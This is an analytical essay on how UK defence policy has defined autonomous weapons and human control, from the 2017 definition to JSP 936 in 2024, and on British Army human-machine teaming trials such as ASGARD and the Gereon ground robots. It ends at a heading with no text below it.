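Under the definition that the UK Ministry of Defence used in 2017 and reprinted in the concept note, a machine was autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could combine that understanding with what it perceived to work towards the result its commander wanted. It could choose between courses of action without relying on human oversight, and people could predict its overall behaviour but not necessarily each step. An automated system followed preset rules and was predictable throughout.

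One example of the difficulty is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an operator launches one over a stretch of desert ten kilometres across, with instructions to attack any air defence radar of a certain type that it detects in the next 40 minutes. Nobody watches it after launch. It finds two such radars, picks the one with the stronger signal and destroys it.

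Under the Pentagon's definition, this munition is an autonomous weapon because it selected and engaged a target without further intervention by an operator. It is not autonomous under the British definition, whose first clause requires a system to understand its commander's intent. The commander wants the radars destroyed so that aircraft can get through that evening, but the munition cannot take that purpose into account. It would attack a radar even if friendly troops had captured it an hour earlier. A British minister could therefore have bought thousands of these munitions and truthfully told Parliament that Britain had no autonomous weapons.

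Article 36 made this complaint in 2018, arguing that a promise not to acquire such weapons could look progressive without limiting how much autonomy Britain gave to real weapons. It also thought the definition had kept Britain from contributing much to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where other states were discussing machines that already existed or soon would.

When the ministry restated its promise in September 2017, it accepted that some of its systems were "very highly automated", such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that defends against incoming missiles. POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, places Phalanx among the automatic air defences that have been in use for more than 20 years and that, by one estimate, 89 countries operate. "Highly automated" is a fair label for a gun that follows rules its engineers wrote, but it fits less well for a loitering munition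 that recognises vehicles with a neural network, because nobody wrote the network's rules. Under the ministry's definitions, such a weapon would be too unpredictable to count as automated and would understand too little to count as autonomous.

A drone that ran on one of today's general-purpose AI models would far more plausibly meet the 2017 definition than any weapon of 2017 did. If the ministry had kept that definition, it might by now have started to cover weapons that the ministry wanted to buy.

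In its 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence asked the government to make its definition "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". Other countries had not agreed on a definition, but the committee's underlying complaint was sound. According to Article 36, members of Parliament pressed the responsible defence minister, Mark Lancaster, several times to amend the definition, and the government refused.

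### Three senses of autonomy

In Annex A of its 2018 concept note, the UK Ministry of Defence explained that people debating autonomy often misunderstand one another because they use the word in three different ways.

In technical discussions, people call a machine autonomous if it can operate for a long time, responds well to its surroundings and needs little or no oversight, regardless of how intelligent it is. Loitering munitions easily meet this definition, and the ministry pointed out that even a landmine sometimes can.

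In ethical and legal debates, "autonomy" implies agency, the power to make one's own decisions. The ministry thought that this sense arguably applied only to sentient beings. It said that no machine would have such autonomy in the era of narrow AI, because every machine works only after a person has set it a task. The munition is therefore not autonomous in this sense.

The ministry preferred to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, measured against a particular task. For example, the munition navigates without help, searches within limits set by a person, and does not select what type of object to attack. A commander can adjust the level of autonomy for each task separately. The note's idea of variable autonomy depends on this understanding of the term.

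In the annex, the ministry restated its promise not to own autonomous weapons, using "autonomous" in the ethical and legal sense. No machine can be autonomous in that sense, so the ministry cannot break the promise. The annex would have been more useful if the ministry had treated autonomy as a matter of degree and said which tasks in an attack it would never hand over to a machine.

The ministry had a reason to be wary of definitions. Chapter 4 of the note describes how Nevada legislators, when they first allowed driverless cars on public roads, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decisions. Ordinary cars do this whenever anti-lock brakes or a crash avoidance system takes over from the driver, so the law unintentionally restricted the sale of commercial vehicles, and the legislators soon repealed it. A careless definition of an autonomous weapon could similarly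 include a guided missile that adjusts its path in flight. The British definition, however, was too narrow.

Article 36 saw the annex as a subtle shift. It acknowledged that the ministry had neither dropped its definition nor offered another, but thought that the idea of degrees of autonomy gave officials a way to discuss how people and software should share each function of a weapon. It wanted the government to explain what control people must keep when they identify targets and apply force to them at particular places and times, rather than rush into a new definition. This was a generous reading of less than two pages of text, but the ministry's later policy mostly supports it.

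### Context-appropriate human involvement

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This is the ministry's current standard, published that June alongside a wider strategy for AI in defence. A person may supervise the weapon in real time, or control it beforehand by setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry decides case by case which is appropriate, depending on the weapon and its use.

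The ministry justified this flexibility with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If the ship's radar first picks one up at 25 kilometres, the crew has less than 15 seconds to respond, and the ship may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. The ministry concluded that people can keep rigorous control of a weapon without always supervising it in real time.

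The Ministry of Defence repeated that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it changed what the term meant. It now rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The new standard clearly covers loitering munitions, which the old definition ignored, because they do all three.

It is less clear whether the munition would pass, because that depends on how tightly the operator limits it. In the example, the operator confined it to an empty desert, one type of radar and 40 minutes. Those limits are a form of human control, and the ministry would probably accept them. If the operator instead sent the same munition over a district with three towns for six hours, to attack any military vehicle, the limits would be so loose that the software would make most of the important decisions. That seems very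 unlikely to count as appropriate human involvement. However, the ministry published no maximum area or duration, and no rule about which kinds of target are suitable, so outsiders cannot tell how loose the limits could be before the ministry would reject them.

The standard is also somewhat circular, because the ministry promises not to have weapons that lack appropriate human involvement and also decides what is appropriate. It is still an improvement on the 2017 definition, which let the ministry avoid the subject, because the ministry now has to make a decision about each real weapon.

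Five ethical principles accompany the standard, covering the effects of AI on people, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. Under the responsibility principle, which is the most relevant to weapons, the officer or official accountable for a system should accept it only if they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. The ministry also called the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". British policy therefore uses both terms from the transatlantic argument, the American "judgement" and the European "control".

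The policy also made human-machine teaming the ministry's default approach to adopting AI, on the grounds that more autonomy does not necessarily make a system more capable. The ministry cited its 2018 note, which had not made teaming official policy. The hypersonic example shows that the ministry expected exceptions to this default.

The ministry did not follow Article 36's advice to support negotiations on a treaty. It said that agreement on definitions would be difficult and that technology might soon overtake them, so it preferred to develop norms of responsible use and to work out which characteristics would make a weapon inherently unlawful. It also relied on legal reviews, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for every new weapon. (The relevant article is number 36, from which the campaign group takes its name.)

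Outsiders had less influence on this part of the policy than on the rest. The ministry's AI ethics panel advised on the ethical principles but, according to the ministry, had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. The panel's members included Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36 and a leading British critic of autonomous weapons.

### *Proceed with Caution*

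In December 2023, a different Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution*. The 2018 committee had thought the official definition of an autonomous weapon was too demanding. The new committee found that the government no longer had an official definition and asked it to adopt one. It also called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life and for an international ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

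The UK government declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons in its February 2024 *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, and relied on the 2022 strategy and policy. It warned that some adversaries might use advanced AI in malign, unsafe and unethical ways, and said that Britain was working with allies on norms for military AI and on holding violators to account.

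An adversary's bad behaviour is a reason to want strong international rules, but it has little bearing on whether Britain should define its own terms. The Nevada story gives the government a better argument. A definition in law or a treaty is hard to correct, and lawyers would search it for gaps. But the committee wanted a working definition, which the ministry could have revised as easily as any other policy.

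### JSP 936 and who approves what

Nine months later, the ministry did define an autonomous system, though not an autonomous weapon, in JSP 936, one of the joint service publications that set rules across the armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) counts a system as autonomous if it can act on "high-level goal-setting" by its human operators. This keeps most of the old definition but no longer requires the machine to understand anything.

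The loitering munition could plausibly meet this test, because its goal is to destroy radars of one type inside an area and it chooses where to search and which radar to hit. Six years later, the Lords committee thus got much of what it had asked for in 2018. But the change has less effect than it would have had then, because the ministry's promise now covers only fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without appropriate human involvement. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under the new definition and still be allowed.

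In 2022 the ministry wrote of "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In 2024 it described context-appropriate involvement as the means of reaching the goal of meaningful human control, the standard that many European states and campaigners prefer. In principle, an official can no longer defend a weapon just by pointing to a person who was involved at some stage, because that involvement has to amount to control over how the system operates and what effects it has. The ministry did not say how to measure this control.

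The most useful parts of JSP 936 are those where the ministry turned the principles into duties. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. For every agreed use of a system, the team responsible for it must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable. If the use changes, the team must review the control again, so a munition that the ministry approved for the desert would need a new review before it could be used in a city. The team must also limit the system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function, and must assess the effects on people separately for each mode or level of autonomy. This last duty is relevant to mode errors like the one behind the Patriot shootdown of the F-18.

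The level of approval depends on how the ministry rates the ethical risk of each use:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

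Under this system, a project can go to ministers even if it is too cheap to reach them on cost alone. This is sensible, because a small piece of software can do great harm. The ministry gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", its term for physical force, and to novel or contentious uses. Read strictly, though, its rule requires referral to the central policy unit only where the level of ethical risk warrants it, so a weapon project does not automatically go to ministers.

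The rating also measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a project team judges the bare munition to be a severe risk, then adds an electronic boundary and a timer that disarms the warhead. If the team concludes that the remaining risk is moderate, the Army can approve the weapon itself. Residual risk is the right measure when the safeguards have a long record, but for a new weapon it is partly a guess, and a low guess keeps the decision within the service that wants the weapon. Under the American Directive 3000.09, by contrast, what a weapon does generally determines whether senior officials review it.

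The criteria for the rating belong in a second part of JSP 936, which the ministry has not made generally available. The ministry described the first part as an aiming point because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. It told organisations that could not comply to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), officials asked the panel for advice on putting the rules into practice but not for comments on the text.

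Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and give the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance. All of them have made the appointment, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Testing and assurance are harder. A 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examines the directive's requirements and the difficulties of applying them, and a summary by PulseAugur, a website that tracks AI research, suggests that assurance methods need more work.

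### The position at the end of 2026

The wording does not appear to have changed since November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of the Responsible AI Senior Officers, refers readers to the 2022 policy and to JSP 936. The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026, but a review need not change the text.

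Plans for using AI have moved much faster than the rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and describes a new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line quickly and in quantity. The largest plan for targeting is the Digital Targeting Web. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from November 2026, says it must connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, air and sea, and argues that its success will depend on trust and organisation as well as technology.

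The Army already has a targeting network called ASGARD and is buying AI software to support human targeting decisions. According to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, 26 companies have won contracts under a framework for this software. The tender notice said the work would focus on the "Decide" element of target acquisition.

This exposes a gap in the standard. Context-appropriate human involvement applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A program that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a gun to fire, is not obviously such a weapon, even if the officer nearly always accepts its advice. JSP 936 does cover decision-support software, and the ministry recognised that plausible but wrong output may mislead users. But the most relevant safeguard is only a recommendation. Where AI advises an operator, the team "should" identify other sources of information, which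 would help show how much the AI influences the decision. The 2018 note had warned of decisions that only look human, and it would be reasonable to make this step compulsory for targeting software.

Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues against the government's plans on the grounds that fast AI leaves little room for human judgement and can erode moral restraint. It cites an American think tank's estimate that one system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for the team as a whole. Not all of these would be decisions to strike, and a team can share them out, but at that rate nobody could examine each one with much care.

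Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, accept that AI brings military advantages. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the Ministry of Defence applies its rules, and warn that rapid investment without such safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States. Cole and Wilkinson worry about dependence on American technology, which a British rule on human control may not fully cover if British officials cannot inspect the software.

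They also describe two cases from 2026 that bear on what human involvement can achieve. In July, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from such a weapon. In the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school. An algorithm had reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated information, and the people overseeing it did not catch the mistake. The British standard would forbid the first weapon if nobody had set it meaningful limits. The second case is more troubling for Britain because human oversight was in place and did not prevent the strike.

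Overton (2026) raises other concerns in two articles from the charity Action on Armed Violence. *Britain's military AI revolution* criticises secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards, while *Autonomous military targeting* criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The second article's criticism is more damaging, because a flexible standard depends on learning from results. If the ministry doesn't know how many civilians its strikes have killed or injured, it cannot tell whether the human involvement it judged appropriate was good enough.

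The UK Ministry of Defence has partial answers to these critics. It already makes testing compulsory in some respects, since teams must set performance targets and show that a system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If a system in use goes outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The ministry also promises as much transparency as security allows, but this is a weak reply to the charge of secrecy because the ministry itself decides what security allows.

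### Whether the standard should be flexible

Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's formula "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. His prediction about casualties is too strong, since faster and more accurate information could also prevent some mistaken strikes.

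A defender of the standard can argue that any fixed rule would be too strict in some situations or too lenient in others. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship's crew could not defend itself against a hypersonic missile, even if there were no civilians within 50 kilometres. In a city, the same rule would be too lenient, because an officer could satisfy it by pressing a button every few seconds without looking at anything. A flexible standard lets the ministry require less human involvement at sea and much more in a city. It also directs attention to whether people can really influence the outcome, which matters more than whether somebody touched a control. The ministry therefore refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system works, and engineers can usually redesign one that does not comply.

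The case against the policy is that the ministry writes the standard, applies it and judges the result, mostly in private. The only detailed example of a weapon in the 2022 policy is the ship's defence, which may fire without a person. The ministry gave no example of a specific weapon that would fail, and in JSP 936 it said that most concepts could probably pass if teams followed the right process. There is therefore no clear limit that engineers can design for or that members of Parliament can hold ministers to. In a long war, when crews have little time to respond to enemy drones, "appropriate" could come to mean whatever is practical, without any change to the policy's wording.

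The objection is persuasive, but it counts against the secrecy more than the flexibility. The ministry could keep judging each weapon in context and still publish a dozen invented cases with its verdict on each, including several that fail. It could start with the loitering munition over the desert and the same munition over the three towns. It could also report each year how many weapons went to each level of approval and how many it rejected. Neither step would help an enemy much. Until the ministry does something like this, outsiders cannot verify that the standard has ever stopped a weapon.

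## How the British forces have built and tested human-machine teams

Most of the public evidence on what Britain did with the 2018 concept note comes from the Army. Its soldiers have used robots to find targets and software to send information about those targets to a headquarters quickly. But the Army has published very little showing how much better soldiers perform with these machines than alone.

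The first large test, Autonomous Warrior, came about six months after the note. In this Army warfighting experiment in late 2018, a battlegroup spent about four weeks on Salisbury Plain trying out prototype drones and ground robots, partly to find ways of getting supplies to the front line without risking a driver. It led mainly to further trials. In February 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence said its next robotics programme would build on lessons from the Army's warfighting experiments and on three projects, which covered robotic vehicles for platoons, tiny drones and autonomous resupply.

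### The Army's plan for 2025, 2030 and 2035

That programme was meant to carry out the British Army's *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems: Generating Human-Machine Teams* (2022). The Army wanted more combat power without more soldiers, faster action than the enemy, and less risk to life, with "metal before flesh" becoming the norm.

The plan distinguishes three kinds of team:

- In an enhanced team, soldiers use machines as tools. The unit keeps its existing structure, and controlling the machines takes a lot of effort.
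- In an integrated team, planners design the unit around people and machines from the start. Soldiers give the machines tasks instead of steering them.
- In a supervised team, the machines do the work better than people could, and people watch over them to keep meaningful human control.

The Army's target for 2025 was a light brigade with its own drones and robots, linked by a mesh network in which each radio relays messages for the others. The target for 2030 was for integrated brigades with new medium-weight vehicles and robots to be able to fight spread out and far from support. By 2035, robots were to be at every level of a division, under junior commanders who had never fought without them.

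The Army expected to use fewer soldiers and more small, cheap machines in close combat, but it did not say how many soldiers it would remove from each platoon or how many robots it would add.

It uses the history of tanks to argue for reorganising units, not just handing out equipment. The British used tanks in 1916 to help the infantry fight much as before, while the Germans of 1939 built a new way of fighting around them. The comparison is fair, but it makes the Army's first stage look weak, because adding robots to an existing brigade is close to what the British did in 1916. It also doesn't indicate which new structure would work.

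The plan handles trust better than the concept note does. The Army wanted trust to be "optimised rather than simply maximised", because operators who trust a machine too much rely on something they may not understand. However, a chart in the plan shows trust rising steadily as technology improves, which seems to assume that the machines will deserve it. The final stage also leaves people to supervise, a job that Hawley, the psychologist who worked on Patriot, thinks people do very poorly.

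The Army promised that its systems would always keep a "safety catch", but didn't explain what that would be. It could be an approval before each shot, a button that aborts an attack, or a limit on where a robot may go, and these give people very different amounts of control. In one illustration, a robot with a heavy machine gun is labelled "engagement authorised", with no indication of who authorised it.

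The plan's glossary also has an entry for "human-machine team", which the 2018 note lacked. But the Army's entry only describes what the 2018 note was about, so there was still no definition that a trial could use.

### The Human Machine Teaming framework

The ministry intended to fund this plan through a framework agreement named Human Machine Teaming, spending about £100 million a year for three years. Under a framework agreement, a buyer approves a group of suppliers in advance and then places orders with them. The ministry wanted enough evidence to decide what to buy in larger quantities later.

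The UK Ministry of Defence reopened the framework to new suppliers in April 2024, with an option to extend it to March 2026. When it reopened, the framework had four parts: hardware, software, professional and technical services, and networks with other supporting equipment. It paid for experiments and small purchases.

The £300 million often cited for the framework is the most the ministry could spend through it, not the amount spent. The ministry's notices describe what it could buy but list no purchases, so they do not show how much went on robots and how much on software or advice. The framework is named after a concept about people and machines, but in practice the ministry used it to buy robotics. None of its four parts is specifically for training soldiers with machines or measuring how well the teams perform, although the services part could cover both.

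### ASGARD in Estonia

ASGARD, the Army's targeting network, is the most ambitious British attempt at teaming so far, and it has moved unusually fast for British defence procurement. The Defence Secretary announced the project in October 2024, companies received contracts in January 2025, and soldiers took a prototype to Estonia four months later for the NATO exercise Hedgehog, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*.

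The soldiers came from the 4th Light Brigade, which has six battalions of light infantry and little artillery of its own. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army’s path to doubling lethality* (2025) describes the targeting process the project was supposed to fix. When troops find a target they cannot shoot at directly, they report it to a headquarters, where the commander weighs it against other targets, an artillery officer advises on weapons, a lawyer advises on whether a strike would be legal, and others make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way. These people work on separate systems, so they swivel their chairs to tell each other what is on their screens.

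ASGARD replaced much of this talking with messages between programs:

1. A drone films a vehicle. Altra, software from the company Helsing, recognises the vehicle in the video and writes a short message in an open format called cursor-on-target.
2. The message travels through an app on soldiers' phones into Lattice, network software from Anduril, which distributes it to other programs.
3. The commander sees the target in Sitaware, the Army's existing command software, and decides what to strike and how.
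4. A program called PRIISM takes the target through legal review, an estimate of collateral damage and the choice of weapon.
5. The order goes to the artillery or to an HX-2, a Helsing drone that flies into its target.

A person therefore decided on the strike in the third step. It is less clear how a lawyer and the program divided the fourth step. The commander also depended on the first step. If Altra had mistaken a tractor for a rocket launcher, the commander would have been choosing from a list that was already wrong. The ministry raised this risk in 2018 when it warned about decisions that only appear to be made by humans. A faster network leaves less time to notice such a mistake.

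General Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said of ASGARD: "What took hours, now takes minutes." DE&S, which buys and supports the forces' equipment, repeated the claim when it described the Dismounted Data System, the first major part of ASGARD to reach soldiers. Neither said how many engagements anybody had timed, or when the timing started and stopped. The claim is still plausible, because much of the old delay came from people relaying information, which computers do very well.

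Walker's other claim, that ASGARD helps to double the Army's lethality, is harder to accept. Calibre Defence points out that the project made targeting faster but did not settle what the Army would fire. A brigade with 20 strike drones can destroy at most 20 vehicles with them, however quickly it finds targets.

ASGARD does not work without its radio links, so in a war they would have to withstand jamming, which Russia is good at. The Army's ordinary radio system, Bowman, carries far too little data for this sort of network, so the brigade used new radios bought for the project. Calibre Defence also noted that Lattice and Sitaware seem to do some of the same things, which is acceptable while ASGARD is an experiment but would make a finished system expensive.

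The ministry has since moved towards a larger version. In January 2026, 26 companies won four-year contracts covering applications, data integration and computing equipment for use near the front, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

### Ground robots as scouts

In Estonia in 2025, drones found the targets. The Army has also been sending ground robots ahead to find targets, chiefly the Gereon, a tracked vehicle from the German company ARX Robotics. Details of the main trials come from Janes (2025); *UGVs put to the test*, in the Army's magazine, Soldier; Defence Leaders' *ARX Robotics UGVs Prove Combat-Ready in Largest Project Convergence Exercise Yet*; and West's *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (2026).

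| Trial | British troops | Machines | Task and reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Guardian, third quarter of 2025 | 11 Brigade and a battlegroup of the 3rd Battalion, Royal Regiment of Scotland | Three small drones, one Gereon, one Viking ground robot | Field tests alongside northern European allies |
| Haraka Storm, Kenya, 2025 | Anti-tank platoon of the 2nd Battalion, Royal Regiment of Scotland | One Gereon, with an HX-2 for the strike | Found an armoured vehicle so that the HX-2 could hit it |
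| Spring Storm, Estonia, 2026 | Mobile Anti-Armour Force | Gereon | Could work up to 20 km ahead of the troops, according to ARX |
| Project Convergence, California, 2026 | British forces with four allies | Eight Gereons | Part of a month of tests on more than 100 technologies |
| Haraka Storm, Kenya, 2026 | 1st Battalion, Duke of Lancaster's Regiment, and the Light Dragoons | Two Gereons | Sent targets into ASGARD and kept watch on a supply route |

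The 2025 trial in Kenya best shows what working in such a team is like. The platoon, playing the enemy, covered the robot in foliage and sent it up to 10 kilometres forward to watch the other side with its camera. Captain Nathan McCrae, the platoon commander, told Soldier magazine that getting it into a good position took about 40 minutes, much less than a patrol would have needed. He would rather risk the robot on unknown ground than "eight soldiers whose welfare I'm responsible for". The platoon needed little training, and the other side found the robot very hard to spot.

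Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* reports that the robot sent the position of the target, an imitation armoured vehicle, back to a headquarters, which then carried out the attack with the HX-2. This was a sensible division of work, because the robot did the exposed and boring part while people at the headquarters decided on the strike.

McCrae's account is good evidence that the robot was useful, since his platoon would otherwise have had to send a patrol. It is weaker evidence of how useful the robot was, as none of the accounts includes a foot patrol attempting the same task. It concerns an enhanced team, the first of the Army's three kinds, because the platoon remained an anti-tank platoon and gained a robot.

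The trials have led to purchases. Forces News' *Army pushes battlefield robotics as autonomous UGVs reshape frontline ops* reports that the Army gave ARX a contract to build ground robots in Britain. Production began in April 2026. West puts capacity at up to 1,800 vehicles a year, but that figure doesn't show how many have been ordered.

4 Brigade is due to go to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027, the month the Mobile Anti-Armour Force takes over from Britain's armoured battlegroup in Estonia, according to Shephard's *MAAF to test Britain’s shift from armour to distributed lethality in Estonia*. Troops on a long deployment will have to keep the machines charged, repaired and connected for months, which exercises hardly test.

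### The claim of a tenfold gain in speed

After the 2026 exercise in Kenya, ARX said that its robots had made the Army's process of finding, deciding on and striking a target ten times faster. West attributed the figure to the company, but Szondy (2026) stated it as fact in the headline *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*.

ARX sells the robot, and no independent measurement has appeared. In *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie*, an article for the Polish technology site Chip, Łysoń (2026) noted that the company gave no method and no times from before or after the change. The company also did not explain what the AI had done. In the statement that West quotes, Brigadier Tom Robinson, who commands 4 Brigade, praised the exercise but did not mention the figure.

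The claim is hard to interpret without a baseline. If ARX compared the robot with a foot patrol that reported by voice over the radio, a tenfold gain is easy to believe, but most of it would come from driving instead of walking and from sending data instead of talking. If ARX compared ASGARD with and without the robot, a gain that large would be remarkable.

The published accounts also omit where a person approved a strike in 2026 and whether the troops fired at the targets the robots found. In Estonia the commander made the decision in Sitaware, and in Kenya in 2025 a headquarters carried out the attack. The Army probably kept a similar arrangement, but nobody has confirmed it.

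The place of the human decision matters to the arithmetic as well as the ethics. Imagine that an engagement used to take 60 minutes, and that the commander and the lawyer spent eight of those minutes considering the target. A tenfold gain would cut the total to six minutes. Even if every other step became instantaneous, the process could not get down to six minutes unless the two of them thought for less time. In general, if people take as long as before,

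maximum gain in speed = total time before ÷ time people spent deciding

Here the limit is 60 ÷ 8, or 7.5. If they had spent only two minutes on the target, the limit would be 30, and a tenfold gain would not require cutting their thinking time. So the most useful figure the Army could publish is the time people spend on each target before and after the machines are introduced, which would show whether people have more or less time for judgement.

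ARX's figure is also easy to confuse with the ministry's goal of a tenfold increase in the Army's lethality over ten years. That goal covers the whole Army and is unrelated to the timing of an exercise in Kenya.

### How teamed decision-makers decide

While the Army was experimenting, the UK Ministry of Defence's concepts centre was studying how machines would affect headquarters. The ministry's *Command and control in the future* (2024) said the resulting joint concept note would appear in late 2024.

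In their UK government paper for this study, Walker and Smeddle treat human-machine teaming in decision-making as inevitable and desirable, because there is now more data than people can handle. They divide the work much as the 2018 note did, using the machine for analysis and leaving the human to deal with uncertainty, but most of what they write about the machine is cautionary.

A person who oversees a machine needs to know how it reached its answer, but even the designers of a large neural network may be unable to explain this. A person may also guess that an enemy is hiding something, while machines are worse at reasoning about what is missing from their data. An enemy can also attack the machine directly, by altering its inputs so that it mistakes a weapon for something harmless, or by poisoning the data it learns from.

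Walker and Smeddle explain that developers can remove poisoned data's influence by retraining the whole system without that data, which is reliable but expensive, or by using a quicker method that may leave traces behind. They considered such methods too uncertain for situations where people could die. A unit that discovered the poisoning during a battle would therefore have to fight on without the tool or use one it could not trust.

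Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a scale from purely human to fully autonomous. The right place on it depends on factors including the time available, the data, the law, the risk and the degree of trust. This is a reasonable way to help a commander choose how much to leave to the machine, but it does not describe what happens when the machine recommends one thing and an experienced officer wants another, which is the hard part of deciding as a team.

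The UK Ministry of Defence published the concept note, *Developing Command and Control* (Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25), in September 2025, later than promised. The document lists the 2018 note and Walker and Smeddle's paper among the documents it draws on. The ministry found that its existing command arrangements could not support forces that fight together on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It wanted command to be resilient, networked, adaptable, integrated and "artificial intelligence-enabled".

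People "must remain at the heart" of command because they have judgement, maintain ethical limits, and can carry on when the technology fails. The last reason is the most durable, since it would hold even if machines came to judge better than people. But officers can only carry on without the machines if they practise doing so.

The ministry also expected AI to protect commanders against faulty decisions and breaches of the law. It could do that, for example, by flagging that a building on the target list is a hospital. The same tool could make officers less careful if they assumed that anything it had not flagged was lawful. The ministry listed cost, energy use, technical failure and deception as limits of AI, and did not want every part of command to depend on it.

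However, the ministry also recommends smaller, more scattered headquarters, because large ones in fixed places are easy to find and destroy. A smaller staff with more data has fewer people to check what the software produces, and will probably rely on it more.

The new note covers only the period to about 2030, because the ministry considered anything later highly speculative. In 2018 the ministry looked ahead to 2035. The shorter horizon seems wise given how quickly AI has changed since then.

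### The 2025 review and the 2026 plan

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made greater use of autonomy an immediate priority. The House of Lords Library notes that under the Review all three services are to operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. For the Army, the Review proposed a "20-40-40" mix, a term also used in *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026). Crewed vehicles would make up 20 percent and would control another 40 percent, consisting of reusable machines such as drones. The remaining 40 percent would be single-use weapons, such as shells, missiles and attack drones.

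These shares presumably describe where the Army's fighting power should come from. They cannot be counts of objects, because an army has far more shells than vehicles. If so, the mix is a much bolder commitment to teaming than anything in the 2018 note, since a small crewed part of the force would have to direct most of the rest. The Army has not shown that it can do this, as none of the trials above used more than eight Gereons.

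The first sum attached to the Review was more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during this Parliament, according to the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The rest of the £5 billion was for lasers and similar weapons. Janes (2026) reports that the detailed plan came a year later, on 30 June 2026, after the Defence Secretary, John Healey, had resigned over it.

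In the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), autonomous systems receive more than £5 billion over four years. The ministry gave prices for most of the items, and they add up as follows:

| Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Navy: uncrewed ships and submarines, carrier drones, mine hunting and seabed protection | £2.9 billion |
| Army: surveillance drones (£310 million), armed drones to work with Apache helicopters (£220 million) and ground robots (£150 million) | £680 million |
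| Cheap, expendable systems for the Army, commandos and special forces | £400 million |
| A centre for uncrewed systems | £310 million |
| Uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters | £300 million |
| Long-range attack drones | £210 million |
| Small drones and other payloads launched from aircraft | £50 million |

The Navy gets well over half of the priced items, although the Army has produced most of the public evidence on teaming. Ground robots like those in Kenya get about 3 percent. The whole £5 billion is less than 2 percent of the £298 billion the ministry will spend over the four years, so it is not yet the budget of a force that relies mainly on machines. ASGARD and the wider targeting web are funded separately, including £1.8 billion for the web.

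Some of the purchases are for human-machine teaming in the strict sense. By 2030 the Army is due to have up to 24 armed drones that work alongside its Apache crews, and a demonstrator for the uncrewed jets should be flying by about then. The ministry calls both kinds of aircraft autonomous, although they would probably not meet its 2017 definition of the term.

Britain's reasons for human-machine teaming have also shifted. In its pages on autonomy, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote about cheap, massed and precise systems, and said that "Speed is decisive". It did not use the phrase "human-machine teaming", but it described a new taskforce that will combine people, data and machines to solve urgent problems in weeks, and that might grow into a new kind of combat team. Britain seems to be following the American move from partnership towards quantity, mainly because of the war in Ukraine.

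### What became of the 2018 recommendations

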